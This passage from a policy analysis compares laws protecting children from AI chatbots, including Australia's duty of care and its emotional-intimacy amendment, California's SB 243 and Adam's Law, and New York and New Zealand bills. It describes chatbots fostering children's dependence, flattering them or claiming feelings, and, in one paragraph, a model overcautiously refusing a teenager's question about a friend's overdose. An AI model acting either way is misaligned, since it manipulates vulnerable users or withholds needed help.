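| **Brazil** | Aimed at children, or likely to be accessed by them | None based on size |

A percentage is clearer than "significant", but it can exclude services with many child users and include services with few. An assistant with 50 million users, 1% of them children, would miss the 2% mark despite having half a million child users, while a companion app with 1,000 users would meet it with 20 child users. The assistant could still be covered under Vermont's other criteria, such as whether a service is directed to children, according to Hunton's *Vermont Enacts Age-Appropriate Design Code*. Under the law's revenue condition, set out in DRM's *Vermont Age-Appropriate Design Code Act*,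 a toy company that makes most of its money in shops could sell a talking bear with a chatbot inside and remain outside the law, whereas the British Code names connected toys. Vermont's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Nebraska's law originally covered only services that made half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data and had more than $25 million in annual revenue, according to CSG Midwest's *Nebraska among states with new laws in 2025* (2025). A chatbot company that made most of its revenue from subscriptions would not have been covered, however many children used its product. The legislature broadened the definition in 2026, according to the legal tracker Ungovr.

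Nebraska's law exempts a service if it has "actual knowledge" that fewer than 2% of its users are minors, so a company that doesn't know its users' ages can't use the exemption. But the Nebraska Legislature's *Bill aimed at protecting youth online passed* explains that the duties are owed to *known* minors. Such a company may therefore be covered by the law but have very few duties under it.

The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 504* (2025) limits this advantage by defining knowledge broadly, to include "all information and inferences known to the covered online service" about a person's age. If a user mentions her eighth-grade maths teacher, an assistant can infer that she is about 13 and adjust its explanation. It is unclear whether the company then "knows" her age or must first record the inference.

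Unlike Nebraska's code, California's requires an impact assessment and, according to Koley Jessen's *Nebraska Enacts Age-Appropriate Design Code Law to Address Children’s Online Privacy*, imposes a duty to prevent foreseeable harm to minors.

Brazil's Digital Statute of the Child and Adolescent (ECA Digital) is broader than any of them. Brazil passed it in September 2025, and it took effect in March 2026. It applies to information technology products and services generally, including operating systems, app stores and games. Under the law, whether children are likely to use a product or service depends on how attractive it is to them, how easily they can get access, and how much risk it poses to their privacy, safety or development.

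The Brazilian law's duties also extend beyond data. Companies must take reasonable measures, from the design stage onwards, to reduce children's exposure to harms such as sexual exploitation, bullying and encouragement of self-harm. A private reply that teaches a child to hide an eating disorder would be a natural concern under this law, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Under the British Code, a regulator would first have to find a problem with how the child's data was used.

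### When the phone tells the app how old the user is

An audience test can establish that children use an assistant without revealing which users they are. Several new laws try to fill that gap by making an app store or operating system send developers an age signal. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, as passed in October 2025 to start in January 2027, works roughly like this:

1. Whoever sets up a phone or computer account enters the user's age or date of birth. The law doesn't require proof.
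2. The operating system puts the user into one of four bands: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult.
3. When the user downloads and opens an app, the developer requests the band.
4. The law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age range, even if it deliberately ignores the signal.

Utah and Texas have stricter laws that require app stores to verify ages, link a child's account to a parent's, and get the parent's consent before the child downloads an app. ECA Digital also requires app stores and operating systems to provide age signals.

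A signal doesn't change which services a law covers, but it makes duties towards known minors much harder to avoid. An assistant company in Nebraska might say it didn't know a particular user was 14, but that would be hard to claim after receiving a signal with the user's age.

The signal can still be wrong, because a parent may enter an incorrect age or a nine-year-old may borrow her mother's tablet. Under the Californian law, a developer with clear and convincing information that the signal is wrong must rely on that information instead. This works for a website where a user has entered a birthday, but a chatbot may have only hints. A user in the adult band who asks for help with a spelling test could be a child, a parent or a primary school teacher. If a child opens an assistant in a browser without an account, there may be no signal at all.

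### The audience test and the test services

Web search, group chats and shared feeds can change whether the UK's Online Safety Act covers an assistant, but they make little difference under the Children's Code. The Code covers all three versions of the same assistant if they attract children, as most would. A company can't take its under-16s app outside the Code by removing search, and making the app for under-16s brings it more clearly within scope.

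A site with published characters is covered too if children use it. As under the EU's Digital Services Act, it doesn't matter who wrote the characters' replies. Cartoon characters and celebrities popular with children count as evidence of a young audience, and many such sites have many of both.

My AI shows that the regulator can examine an assistant inside a messaging app separately from the app itself. That is a better result than in Australia, where the assistant shares the app's exemption. If separate companies run the app and the assistant, though, applying the law requires determining which of them controls the data and whether the app passes on any age signal.

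A commercial AI tutor for school pupils is clearly likely to attract children. The audience test covers it despite its good purpose, so any allowance for that purpose has to come from the duties the law imposes. For example, the provider may have a compelling reason to track which kinds of fraction problems a pupil gets wrong, but not to use those mistakes for advertising.

Audience tests assume that a service can form some idea of who its audience is, and AI agents may make that harder. These laws cover an agent's provider if children use the agent, but the websites it visits may detect only software. If thousands of teenagers sent agents to read a gossip site that few of them would open themselves, the site's visitor figures could show almost no children, even though children read its stories every day.

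### Does a wide test mean checking everyone's age?

Because an audience test covers so much, critics worry that ordinary services will demand identification from everybody. When the Code appeared, the Open Rights Group's *Data Regulator pushes ahead with age gates* warned that age verification could become a barrier to adults seeking lawful news, opinion and social media.

The Code lets a company avoid this by either establishing users' ages with a degree of certainty that fits the risks or applying the standards to everyone. The second option is quite practical for an assistant's handling of data. The company could leave memory and profiling off for all users and let adults turn them on with two taps. Most adults would lose little, and nobody would have to show ID.

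But AI companies increasingly promote personalization as a reason to use their assistants. A company that expects most people never to change a default has a commercial reason to identify adults, so that it can leave memory on for them. Regulators' recent emphasis on enforcing minimum ages gives companies another reason to do so, at least for services whose terms exclude children.

Making duties proportionate also addresses the objection better for data than for conversation. A company can give adults the same privacy settings as children without much harm, but it can't sensibly limit them to answers suitable for children, because a nurse needs to ask about overdoses and a novelist may want help writing a murder scene. Laws like Brazil's, which cover what children encounter as well as what happens to their data, therefore put more pressure on companies to tell adults and children apart.

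However, proportionality could become an excuse for doing little. The children's rights group 5Rights Foundation argues in *The Age Appropriate Design Code can protect children from AI harms* that the Code could already deal with many harms from AI, but that no service has fully complied with it. If that is right, insufficient enforcement may be a bigger problem than the breadth of the definition.

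Snap's approach to My AI is a reasonable compromise for many assistants. Snap used the lower of a user's declared and inferred ages to decide how the chatbot should respond, and did not require everyone to prove their age. Such a system will treat some adults as teenagers. Most of them can accept a more careful answer about alcohol, but if they lose access to the assistant, they will need a way to prove their age, and the company will end up collecting identity documents.

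## Laws that impose a general duty to prevent harm

The UK Children's Code covers most AI assistants, but it mainly governs what companies do with children's data. A law that imposes a duty of care can cover just as many services, and it requires companies to prevent harm. Australia's Parliament passed such a law, the Digital Duty of Care, in November 2026.

### A model from workplace safety

Lorna Woods, a law professor, and William Perrin, a former British civil servant, developed the idea of an online duty of care for the Carnegie UK Trust, a charitable foundation. They published a full proposal with Maeve Walsh in April 2019, and Carnegie UK Trust's *Draft Online Harm Reduction Bill* turned it into draft legislation. The bill's explanatory notes describe a "high-level framework" for regulating online systems that may cause harm. According to the notes, Ofcom would enforce this framework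 independently of ministers.

Their model was the UK's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". This general duty doesn't depend on a list of dangerous machines, so it can cover machines that Parliament didn't foresee in 1974. A warehouse that bought its first robots in 2015, for example, already had to keep its staff safe around them.

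Woods and Perrin wanted online safety law to last in the same way. They thought online services changed too quickly and did too many different things for legislators to write a rule for each. A company is also better placed than Parliament to find the risks in its own product. They therefore defined the duty by its result, preventing harm, and left companies to work out how to achieve it.

The proposal for a general duty still had to define which services owed it. It concentrated on services where people communicate with each other or publish to an audience. The UK's Online Safety Act kept a similarly narrow scope, so it can fail to cover a one-to-one chatbot.

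The comparison with factories is also imperfect, because the cost of a blade guard usually falls only on the employer, while a measure that keeps one child out of a harmful conversation may keep another child out of a conversation she needs.

Australia came to the idea of a general duty partly because of gaps in its social media law. In November 2025, a Senate committee report, the Parliament of Australia's *Complementary and alternate approaches to online safety*, recorded evidence that the minimum age law misses some platforms and some of the ways platforms cause harm. It cited an independent review of the Online Safety Act, which had found that a focus on content leaves out harm from "contact and conduct". According to the Office of Impact Analysis, the review also concluded that the Act had not kept up with changes online.

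### Almost every online service

The Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), published in draft on 8 September 2026, shows in detail how the government meant the duty to work. Parliament later changed parts of the bill, most importantly by adding a rule on chatbots, a right to sue and higher penalties.

The draft applies to social media services, internet providers, hosting companies, search engines, app stores and "relevant electronic services", which are mainly email, messaging and multiplayer games. It also applies to companies that make, supply, maintain or install equipment for using some of these services. Another class covers services that let users generate material with AI and share it through one of the other services.

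Most chatbots would be covered even without that AI class, because they already fall into an older one, the "designated internet service", which is the residual category of Australia's Online Safety Act. Broadly, a service qualifies if it lets people access material, including text, over the internet and no other class, such as social media, messaging or on-demand television, already includes it. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's issues paper lists ordinary websites, apps and many generative AI services, including chatbots, as examples.

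An assistant with one user and no web access falls within the law because it sends text over the internet, whether it is a companion, a search engine or a homework tool. The separate AI class may matter more for unusual products, such as an image generator that runs entirely on a child's phone and has a button for posting the results.

The residual category also keeps products covered when their features change. If a company removes group chat from its assistant, the assistant may no longer fit its original class, but it then falls into the residual category and the company owes the same general duty. Under the UK Act, removing features can instead take an assistant out of scope.

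The draft makes both those who provide a service and those in a position to exercise day-to-day control over it responsible for the service. This could be useful when one company supplies the model and another puts it into an app, because both may owe the duty.

### The harms on the list

Under the draft, everyone responsible for an online service must ensure "a safe online environment", so far as is reasonably practicable. That phrase has three parts:

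- People of any age must be protected from **seriously harmful material and conduct**. The list includes child sexual abuse, grooming, threats of violence, support for terrorism, and anything that encourages suicide, self-harm or illegal drug use.
- Children must also be protected from **material and conduct harmful to children**, which includes pornography, encouragement of disordered eating, dangerous stunts and bullying, and from harms associated with a service's design features.
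- On **social media services**, features such as endless feeds and personalised recommendations must not operate for under-16s.

Most of these items would easily apply to a chatbot. Tips on hiding an eating disorder, for example, count as instruction for disordered eating regardless of where the model got them. The draft also states that material or conduct can cause harm "whether or not" a user engages in it. This wording avoids the problem under British law of deciding which of a chatbot's words count as a user's.

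The draft covers emotional dependence less clearly. Its list for children ends with anything else that "could inflict serious harm to a child", and the communications minister can add further items. A regulator could have used that catch-all against a manipulative chatbot, but it would have had to show that the chatbot could seriously harm a child, and the company would probably have disputed the evidence.

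The provision on design features is a second way the draft could cover AI assistants. The draft names the same features as the minimum age law, but it says that design features *include* them, so others can count too. An assistant's memory, follow-up prompts and evening notifications could all qualify. But outside social media, a company has to protect children only from harms associated with such features, so somebody still has to identify the harm.

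### What is "reasonably practicable"?

The draft's test of what a company must do closely resembles the one in Australia's workplace safety laws. A company must first weigh how likely the harm is, how bad it could be, what the company knows or should know about it, and what measures exist. It then considers cost and the effect on privacy, including whether either is "grossly disproportionate" to the risk. This standard favours safety, because a company may have to take a measure that costs a little more than it seems to be worth.

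The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's report, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), considered how the bill treats cost and privacy and whether its standard is clear enough.

The draft also requires each provider to produce a written assessment of all reasonably foreseeable risks, in which it identifies the features and systems that create them, describes what it is doing about them and explains why it expects those measures to work. The provider must repeat the assessment at least once a year, keep each one for six years, and give it to the eSafety Commissioner within 30 days of a request.

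A provider must also do a new assessment before any change that could introduce new risks. This suits AI assistants well, because the company has to assess a feature such as group chats or memory before children get it.

### Penalties and the right to sue

Telecompaper's *Australia introduces Digital Duty of Care bill for online platforms* reported a maximum penalty of A$109.2 million in the bill as introduced. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reported that the final deal between the government and the Greens raised penalties to 5% of global revenue. This exceeds the earlier maximum only for companies with revenue above about A$2.2 billion, so the change mainly affects the largest firms.

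The draft also lets eSafety take milder action, either by issuing a formal warning or by directing a company to take specified steps, with a penalty for ignoring the direction.

The September draft relied on the regulator, eSafety, for all enforcement. The law as passed also aims to let people who were harmed sue for compensation. Lawsuits may change how companies behave more than fines do, because eSafety can investigate only a limited number of companies and may not choose the one that harmed a particular child.

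It is less clear who can be sued. Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University whom So quotes, described a right to sue social media companies over the design and operation of their platforms. *Digital duty of care laws* (Taylor, 2026) also presented the right as part of "Australia's new social media laws". But Aashish Srivastava of Monash University linked it to breaches of the digital duty of care, which chatbot providers also owe. If the right covers only social media, a family could use it to sue over Instagram but would have to rely on eSafety or ordinary negligence law if a chatbot caused the harm.

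Under the draft, the duty starts 12 months after royal assent, the formal approval that turns a bill into an Act. On that timetable, companies have until about the end of 2027. The same reform repeals Australia's existing online industry codes, including rules on AI companions, so the general duty will have to cover some of what those more specific rules cover now.

### The emotional-intimacy amendment

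On 28 October the House of Representatives passed the bill with an amendment from Kate Chaney, an independent MP, which the government supported. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had said the day before that stories of people calling a chatbot their best friend should be "a huge wake up call" for Parliament. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026) gives the wording from a report in the Guardian. It adds certain AI chatbot activity to the list of harms, and each part of it narrows or widens the rule:

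1. **"Material or conduct."** This covers what a chatbot says, and probably also what it does, such as sending a message at midnight because a child has gone quiet.
2. **"Simulates emotional intimacy."** "I missed you today" probably qualifies. "That sounds like a hard day" probably doesn't, or the rule would forbid ordinary kindness.
3. **"Encourages or fosters a child's dependence on it."** A chatbot that asks a child not to log off is encouraging dependence. "Fosters" is wider, because a chatbot could foster dependence without any such request and without its maker intending it.
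4. **"In place of human relationships."** The dependence has to displace other people. A boy who rehearses difficult conversations with an assistant and then has them with his friends may rely on it heavily without meeting this condition.

The rule applies only when all four elements are present, so neither intimacy nor dependence is enough alone. A chatbot that plays a child's grandmother in a bedtime story is intimate but probably isn't covered. The rule also doesn't cover an assistant just because a pupil can't do algebra without it.

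The amendment extends a definition of harm, and companies must then protect children from that harm as far as is reasonably practicable. Headlines calling it a ban could mislead companies, because children can still use chatbots, as Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* notes. That article could also mislead them by describing the rule as covering chatbots "designed to" simulate intimacy, since the wording in the Guardian's report doesn't mention design. The difference matters for general-purpose assistants because the rule depends on what the chatbot does with the child, and some children use these assistants as companions even though nobody designed them for that.

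The amendment also spares eSafety from having to persuade a court that emotional dependence on a chatbot could seriously harm a child. Because dependence of this kind is on the list of harms, eSafety only has to prove the four parts. This is probably the amendment's most important effect, since researchers may disagree for years about how much harm such dependence does.

The amendment very probably survived into the final law. The government had supported it, and the Greens had been asking for a stronger law. The Senate passed the bill after the deal with the Greens. The changes So reports from that deal, including higher penalties and a choice to turn off recommendation algorithms, don't affect the amendment.

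### Applying the duty to the test services

At least one provider of each of the seven test services owes the duty, whereas none of the purpose, feature or service-type tests covers all seven services. The disputes are now about what each provider should do.

Whether an assistant can search the web doesn't affect whether these laws cover it, but search adds risks, so the provider needs to filter the results. A provider that has switched search off still needs to test what its model produces without it. Group chats add the risks of bullying and contact with strangers.

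One of the few remaining questions about categories is whether an assistant with a feed of shared creations is social media. If people came to use it mainly for socialising, it could become a "social media service", and its recommendations and endless feed would have to be off for under-16s. The draft lets the minister settle doubtful cases by declaring that a service is or isn't social media.

A company whose site publishes characters written by users can't avoid the duty by arguing that a user wrote Luna, the character who talked to a 13-year-old for an hour, because Luna's private replies count as material or conduct on the service regardless of who wrote her. The company can reasonably say that it can't read all of its thousands of characters before publication. But it controls the model that generates all their replies, and could instruct that model not to discourage children from seeing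 their friends, whatever a character's description says.

The duty of care applies to messaging services, so an assistant inside a messaging app isn't exempt. WhatsApp's exemption is from the minimum age law. The draft limits the duty for lawful private communications "solely between consenting adults", but a conversation between a child and a model doesn't qualify because neither is a consenting adult.

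The school tutor falls under the same duty as a companion app, but its provider should have much less to do to meet it. If the tutor only marks fractions and refuses other subjects, a short assessment may be enough. A tutor that chats freely about a pupil's day has more of the risks of a general-purpose assistant, even if a school paid for it.

When an agent summarises social media, two companies may each be able to prevent the same harm. Suppose a 14-year-old's agent reads a thread that praises extreme dieting, then gives her the five best tips from it. The social network could have removed the thread, and the agent's provider could have kept it out of the summary. The network may detect only software accessing the thread, whereas the agent's provider may well know that a child is reading the summary. It therefore seems reasonable to expect more of the agent's provider than the draft's general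 wording specifies.

### A lonely 14-year-old

Maya is 14 and has just changed schools. She starts using a general-purpose assistant for homework. It remembers past conversations, so when she mentions that nobody sat with her at lunch, it asks the next day whether lunch went any better. After three months she talks to it every evening, and she has stopped replying to her cousin. The assistant has never encouraged her to hurt herself or said anything sexual.

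The law covers the provider, but the provider could argue that nothing harmful has happened. It could say that asking about lunch is considerate, that Maya was lonely before she opened the app, and that daily use isn't dependence, since plenty of teenagers talk to the same friend every evening.

eSafety might answer that the conversations should be judged together. The draft says that "any combination of material and conduct" can cause harm. One question about lunch is harmless, but three months of warm questions from something that is always free, never bored and never asks for anything back could add up to simulated intimacy. If the assistant also told her "you can always talk to me instead" when she complained about her cousin, the case would be much stronger, because that reply comes close to the words "in place of human relationships".

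If eSafety is right about the harm, the provider's next argument is about what it could reasonably have done. It could cheaply have instructed the model not to claim feelings for users who may be children, had it ask now and then about the people in Maya's life, turned off evening notifications for teenagers, and tested long conversations as well as single replies. The provider would struggle to show that the cost of these measures was grossly disproportionate.

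Other measures are more difficult. The company could have software search every teenager's conversations for signs of isolation, and perhaps alert a parent when it finds them. Maya might then stop confiding in anyone. The draft requires the company to consider the loss of privacy, but doesn't specify how much weight to give it against a moderate risk of dependence.

Memory makes the problem worse because it helps create the attachment and also gives the company evidence of it. A company that stores "user has no friends at her new school" would struggle to argue that it couldn't have known about the risk. It could respond by storing less, which would make the assistant less intimate. That may be good for Maya, but it could also make the company less able to notice when she is in trouble.

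The duty is to take precautions, so whether a provider has complied doesn't depend on what happened to Maya. A provider could comply even if she still became dependent, as long as it had studied this risk, taken sensible steps and checked whether they worked. If it had never considered the risk, it could be in breach even if Maya made friends in June and forgot about the app. If she can sue, she would presumably also have the problem of proving that the assistant made her worse off, because she was already having a lonely term.

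### How much uncertainty is too much?

Critics object that companies can't comply with a duty to prevent harm unless they know what counts as harm. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, told the Senate inquiry in its submission that the bill's definitions were too broad. It asked for clear obligations and rules aimed at "demonstrable harms" (Johnson and Ambrose, 2026, *Comments to Australia’s Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications*).

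The usual reply, that the law deals only with serious harm and lists what that means, is partly right. The lists are fairly specific about most kinds of content, and more so than the phrase "duty of care" alone. But not every part of the draft requires the harm to be serious. The general category for children does, whereas the minister can add anything that "may cause harm to children". Companies must also assess "all reasonably foreseeable risks", including ones that the rest of the duty might not require them to address.

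Guidance from eSafety could remove much of the uncertainty, but the draft only allows the Commissioner to publish guidelines and doesn't require it. The most useful guidance for AI companies would probably be worked examples of conversations, because the difference between warmth and simulated intimacy is hard to define and can depend on a few words, as with "I'm glad you told me" and "I'm glad you told me and nobody else".

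The worry about lawful speech is more serious. The Liberal Party's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* argued that the draft gave politicians too much power over what Australians may see and gave journalism too little protection. Mallesons said the draft might have a chilling effect on expression. The item on "hostile attitudes towards women or gender equality" is an obvious example, since people could disagree in good faith about whether it covers a religious sermon or an argument about quotas. Communications minister Anika Wells replied that the law was about content promoting hatred and violence, and had nothing to do with "disagreeing with feminism". Parliament changed the wording before passing the bill, which suggests that the criticism had some merit.

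The draft requires the minister to seek the Commissioner's advice before adding a new harm, but the minister only has to "have regard" to that advice. The bill that reached the Senate also excluded some material from its definitions of harm. In discussing these exclusions, the committee considered health information, harm reduction, public interest material and religion.

Too much caution in an assistant mostly leads to refusals. Suppose a 15-year-old asks what to do if a friend has taken too many pills. A company afraid of the law might have its model decline anything about overdoses, when the right answer is to call an ambulance and stay with the friend. An exclusion for harm-reduction material would help, provided companies trust it. The duty should also discourage such a refusal, because failing to help in an emergency is a foreseeable risk too. But companies may fear being blamed for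 a bad answer more than for no answer. The chatbot amendment drew a similar complaint. TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’* reported that critics called the system "Orwellian", which seems exaggerated for a rule that has four conditions and protects only children.

Johnson and Ambrose also warned about the effect on encrypted messages and about frivolous lawsuits. The draft's exception for private communications between consenting adults helps only if an encrypted service can tell which users are adults. A vague duty is easier to follow when a single regulator interprets it. If thousands of users can sue, different judges may decide what was reasonable, and their early rulings could conflict.

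Small firms have the least money to spend on finding out what a broad law means. Wells said the law would not cover low-risk small businesses, such as a café or bookkeeper with a website. But the draft exempts such a business only if the minister makes an order, on the grounds that a service poses little risk or has few users in Australia.

The first ground is sensible. The second could be a problem for AI companions, because a small app might have only 400 Australian users and still seriously harm some of them. The minister doesn't have to exempt such an app, and can attach conditions to an exemption or limit it to the yearly assessment. An order based on risk alone would suit the café better.

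## Laws that name AI chatbots and companions

Australia's duty of care covers most chatbots because they send text over the internet. Several other governments have written rules specifically for chatbots, so they don't have to treat a conversation as a feed or a search result, but they do have to decide which chatbots to cover. A narrow definition covers apps that sell artificial romantic partners and friends, while a wide one also covers the assistant a child uses for chemistry homework.

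| Law or proposal | What coverage mainly depends on | General-purpose assistants | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 243** | What the chatbot is capable of | Probably covered | In force |
| **California, Adam's Law** | Same definition, with duties about features and outputs | Probably covered | Signed September 2026; most duties start July 2027 |
| **New York, first companion law** | Design and behaviour | Disputable | In force since November 2025 |
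| **New York, S9051B** | Ongoing, adaptive responses | Probably covered | Passed both houses; sent to the governor in June 2026 |
| **New Zealand bill** | Primary design | Excluded | No first reading before the November 2026 election |
| **UK plans** | Main content, features, or being a chatbot at all | Covered by some measures | Detailed definitions to come in regulations |
| **US GUARD Act** | Design for the ban, any chatbot for age checks | Partly covered | Federal bill |

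### What a chatbot is capable of

California's Senate Bill 243 (CalMatters, *SB 243*, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that people talk to in ordinary language and that gives adaptive, human-like responses. The system must also be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across several interactions.

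The definition of a companion chatbot doesn't mention marketing or what most people use the product for. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can all keep up a friendly conversation for weeks, so they probably qualify. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a later bill that uses the same definition, took this view of ChatGPT and Gemini, noting that many such systems speak in the first person, use emotional language and recall earlier chats. An analysis by the Assembly's judiciary committee (California Legislature, 2026) described companion chatbots more narrowly, as products marketed for emotional support, which fits Replika much better than ChatGPT.

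SB 243 has three exclusions, all fairly narrow:

- **Work tools.** The law excludes a bot used *only* for purposes such as customer service, technical assistance, or productivity and analysis related to source information. An airline's refund bot qualifies, but a general-purpose assistant doesn't, because people also use it for other things.
- **Game characters.** The character must stick to the game and be unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A talking dragon loses the exclusion if a player can get it to discuss her parents' divorce.
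- **Smart speakers.** A stand-alone voice assistant is excluded only if it doesn't sustain a relationship or produce responses likely to stir a user's emotions. This fits a speaker that sets timers better than one with a modern chatbot inside.

It is unclear what counts as meeting "social needs". A recipe bot that tells jokes, for example, might make a lonely person feel better. Companies with products at the edges of the definition will have to guess whether it covers them, though the makers of the main assistants can be more certain.

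The original duties were light enough that a wrong guess would rarely be disastrous. Every operator must have a protocol to stop its chatbot from producing suicide and self-harm content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. An operator that knows a user is a minor must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Earlier drafts would have required companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging people to use a chatbot more, but legislators removed this requirement.

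### What the maker designed it for

New Zealand's Online Safety Bill puts AI companions in a separate category from the social platforms covered by its feature test. MinterEllisonRuddWatts describes the category as services "designed primarily to simulate a social, emotional, or personal relationship". The New Zealand National Party's *Online Safety (Minimum Age and Child Safety Risk Assessment) Bill Summary* leaves out the word "primarily". Without it, the category could include an assistant designed mainly to be useful but also to be friendly. But the bill excludes general-purpose AI chatbots, which suggests that the narrower reading, with "primarily", is right.

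The law firm warns that the line may not be easy to draw. Suppose an app called Study Pal explains fractions, remembers a child's birthday and greets her with "I was hoping you'd come back". Its maker would call it a general-purpose assistant. A regulator might look at the instructions the company gave the model, the app's advertisements, and whether the company measured success by children's marks or by how long they spent on the app.

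Under the bill, a companion service would have to check users' ages and assess risks, with penalties of up to NZ$40 million or 10% of global turnover. A general-purpose chatbot would have neither duty, even if some children used it in the same way.

The government's coalition partners opposed the bill, and in August 2026 the prime minister conceded that it would not reach a first reading before the election, according to News Wire's *Social media ban for under 16s introduced* (2026). In October the Labour Party promised to send the bill to a select committee within 100 days if it led the next government, according to News Wire's *Labour pledges under-16 social media ban to select committee in 100 days* (2026). Labour also promised a separate duty of care law, which might cover the assistants that this bill leaves out. Both Labour and National were still pushing for a ban after the election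 on 7 November, according to *Bipartisan push to ban teens from social media in New Zealand* (2026) from the World Socialist Web Site, which opposes a ban.

The UK plans to use a similar test for a narrower group of products. In June 2026 the government announced it would keep under-18s off chatbot services that "primarily offer sexualised content". The restriction should cover an AI girlfriend app built around sex, but not an assistant that occasionally writes an explicit story when asked.

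New York's first companion law covers AI designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Many assistants now remember what users tell them and will discuss personal problems. They less often ask about a user's feelings unprompted, so that condition may decide whether the law covers them. Companies must tell users that a companion is not human and refer those who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline, as WSKG (2025) reported. The law applies to adults too. Governor Kathy Hochul wrote to AI companies when the law took effect, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025).

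The GUARD Act, a federal bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. As introduced, it defined a companion as a chatbot designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication. The word "facilitate" is loose enough that a company might worry the definition covers an assistant trained to respond kindly to sad users. The bill would also require companies to check the ages of all AI chatbot users. Reason Foundation's *Examining California’s new tech-related laws* called it effectively an outright ban on chatbot use by minors. The bill's wording doesn't go that far, but companies unsure whether their chatbots count as companions might well exclude children.

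California considered another approach in 2025 with AB 1064, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Its definition depended on whether a chatbot was intended to fulfil a child's need for human connection or foreseeably would, according to her office's *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots*. A company that could see lonely 13-year-olds using its product as a friend could not have avoided the definition by calling it a productivity tool. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

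### What it says and which features it has

A law can also cover chatbots broadly and restrict only certain features or replies. Under the British plans, chatbots that don't primarily offer sexualised content still couldn't give children features that enable sexually explicit or sexual role-playing content. A general-purpose assistant could keep its under-18 users as long as it didn't offer them those features.

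The UK's planned breaks for under-18s would cover even more chatbots, because only business and customer service bots are exempt. An expert panel will advise DSIT on how often the breaks should happen and how long they should last. The government is also considering action against chatbots that give children harmful mental health advice, including banning children from some services if other safeguards aren't enough.

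California's SB 1119, which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, is much more detailed. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot but replaces that law's duties towards users known to be minors.

From July 2027, four settings will be on by default for under-18s, and only a parent will be able to change them:

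1. The chatbot doesn't carry information from one conversation into later ones, with some exceptions, including a partial one for children aged 16 and over.
2. It sends no push notifications.
3. A single session lasts no more than an hour.
4. Total chatting time is no more than two hours a day across all the companion chatbots one company runs.

When a user is a child, companies must also take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from claiming to be conscious or to have emotions, expressing romantic interest, discouraging breaks, encouraging the child to rely on them for emotional support, or claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship. The same duty applies to "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

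These rules would help Maya, the lonely 14-year-old whose assistant asked how lunch had gone. By default, her assistant would not remember yesterday's lunch, and it should not tell her to turn to it instead of her cousin. A regulator would not have to prove that she had become dependent on it. But the rules are less effective at catching a pattern, because Maya could stop seeing anyone else over three months in which every reply was mild and proportionate.

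An assistant with its memory turned off doesn't clearly fall outside SB 243's definition, which depends on what a system is capable of. If a parent can turn the memory back on, the system can still sustain a relationship. A company that built a separate children's app with no memory would have a better argument, but the app might still meet a child's social needs in a single evening.

Under the final text of the California law, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm by a child must do at least one of two things: notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, if that wouldn't put the child at risk of serious harm, or give the child a quick way to reach a crisis helpline. A separate rule requires the operator to notify a parent, if practicable, once it knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. News reports simplified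 these rules. For example, Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that operators would have to alert parents if a chatbot detected a threat of self-harm.

The law also seems to leave a gap in early 2027. It deletes SB 243's rules for known minors without setting a later date for the deletion. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, but the main replacement rules don't start until July. Read literally, the law means that for six months companies will have no specific Californian duty to remind children to take a break.

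New York's legislature passed its own bill on chatbot outputs, S9051B, in June 2026. The State Senate's text of the bill calls the outputs it restricts "unsafe AI companion features". According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, the bill covers AI companions that give ongoing, adaptive responses. For users under 18, it prohibits replies that suggest the AI is human, flatter the user, appeal to emotion, or state or imply that the AI has a personal or professional relationship with the user. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) adds that operators would have to use age assurance.

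The reference to professional relationships could cause problems for schools. A tutoring bot that says "as your maths teacher, I think you should try question four again" implies both a professional relationship and a role of authority, though the sentence is harmless and probably useful to the child. The Business Council of New York State called the bill's definition of a chatbot overly broad and said it would effectively ban minors from useful tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

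Since March 2026, Australia's industry codes have required providers of AI companions to protect children from sexual material and material that encourages self-harm. The codes will apply until the duty of care replaces them.

### How children use chatbots

Most children who use chatbots use general-purpose ones, mainly for practical things. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025 and found that 64% used chatbots. ChatGPT was the most popular at 59%, followed by Gemini at 23% and Meta AI at 20%. Only 9% used Character.AI, the best-known site for talking to AI characters.

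In the same survey, 12% of all teenagers had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and 16% for casual conversation. More than half had used one to search for information or for help with schoolwork. Ofcom reported a similar figure for Britain, where about 9% of chatbot users aged 8 to 17 used chatbots for company.

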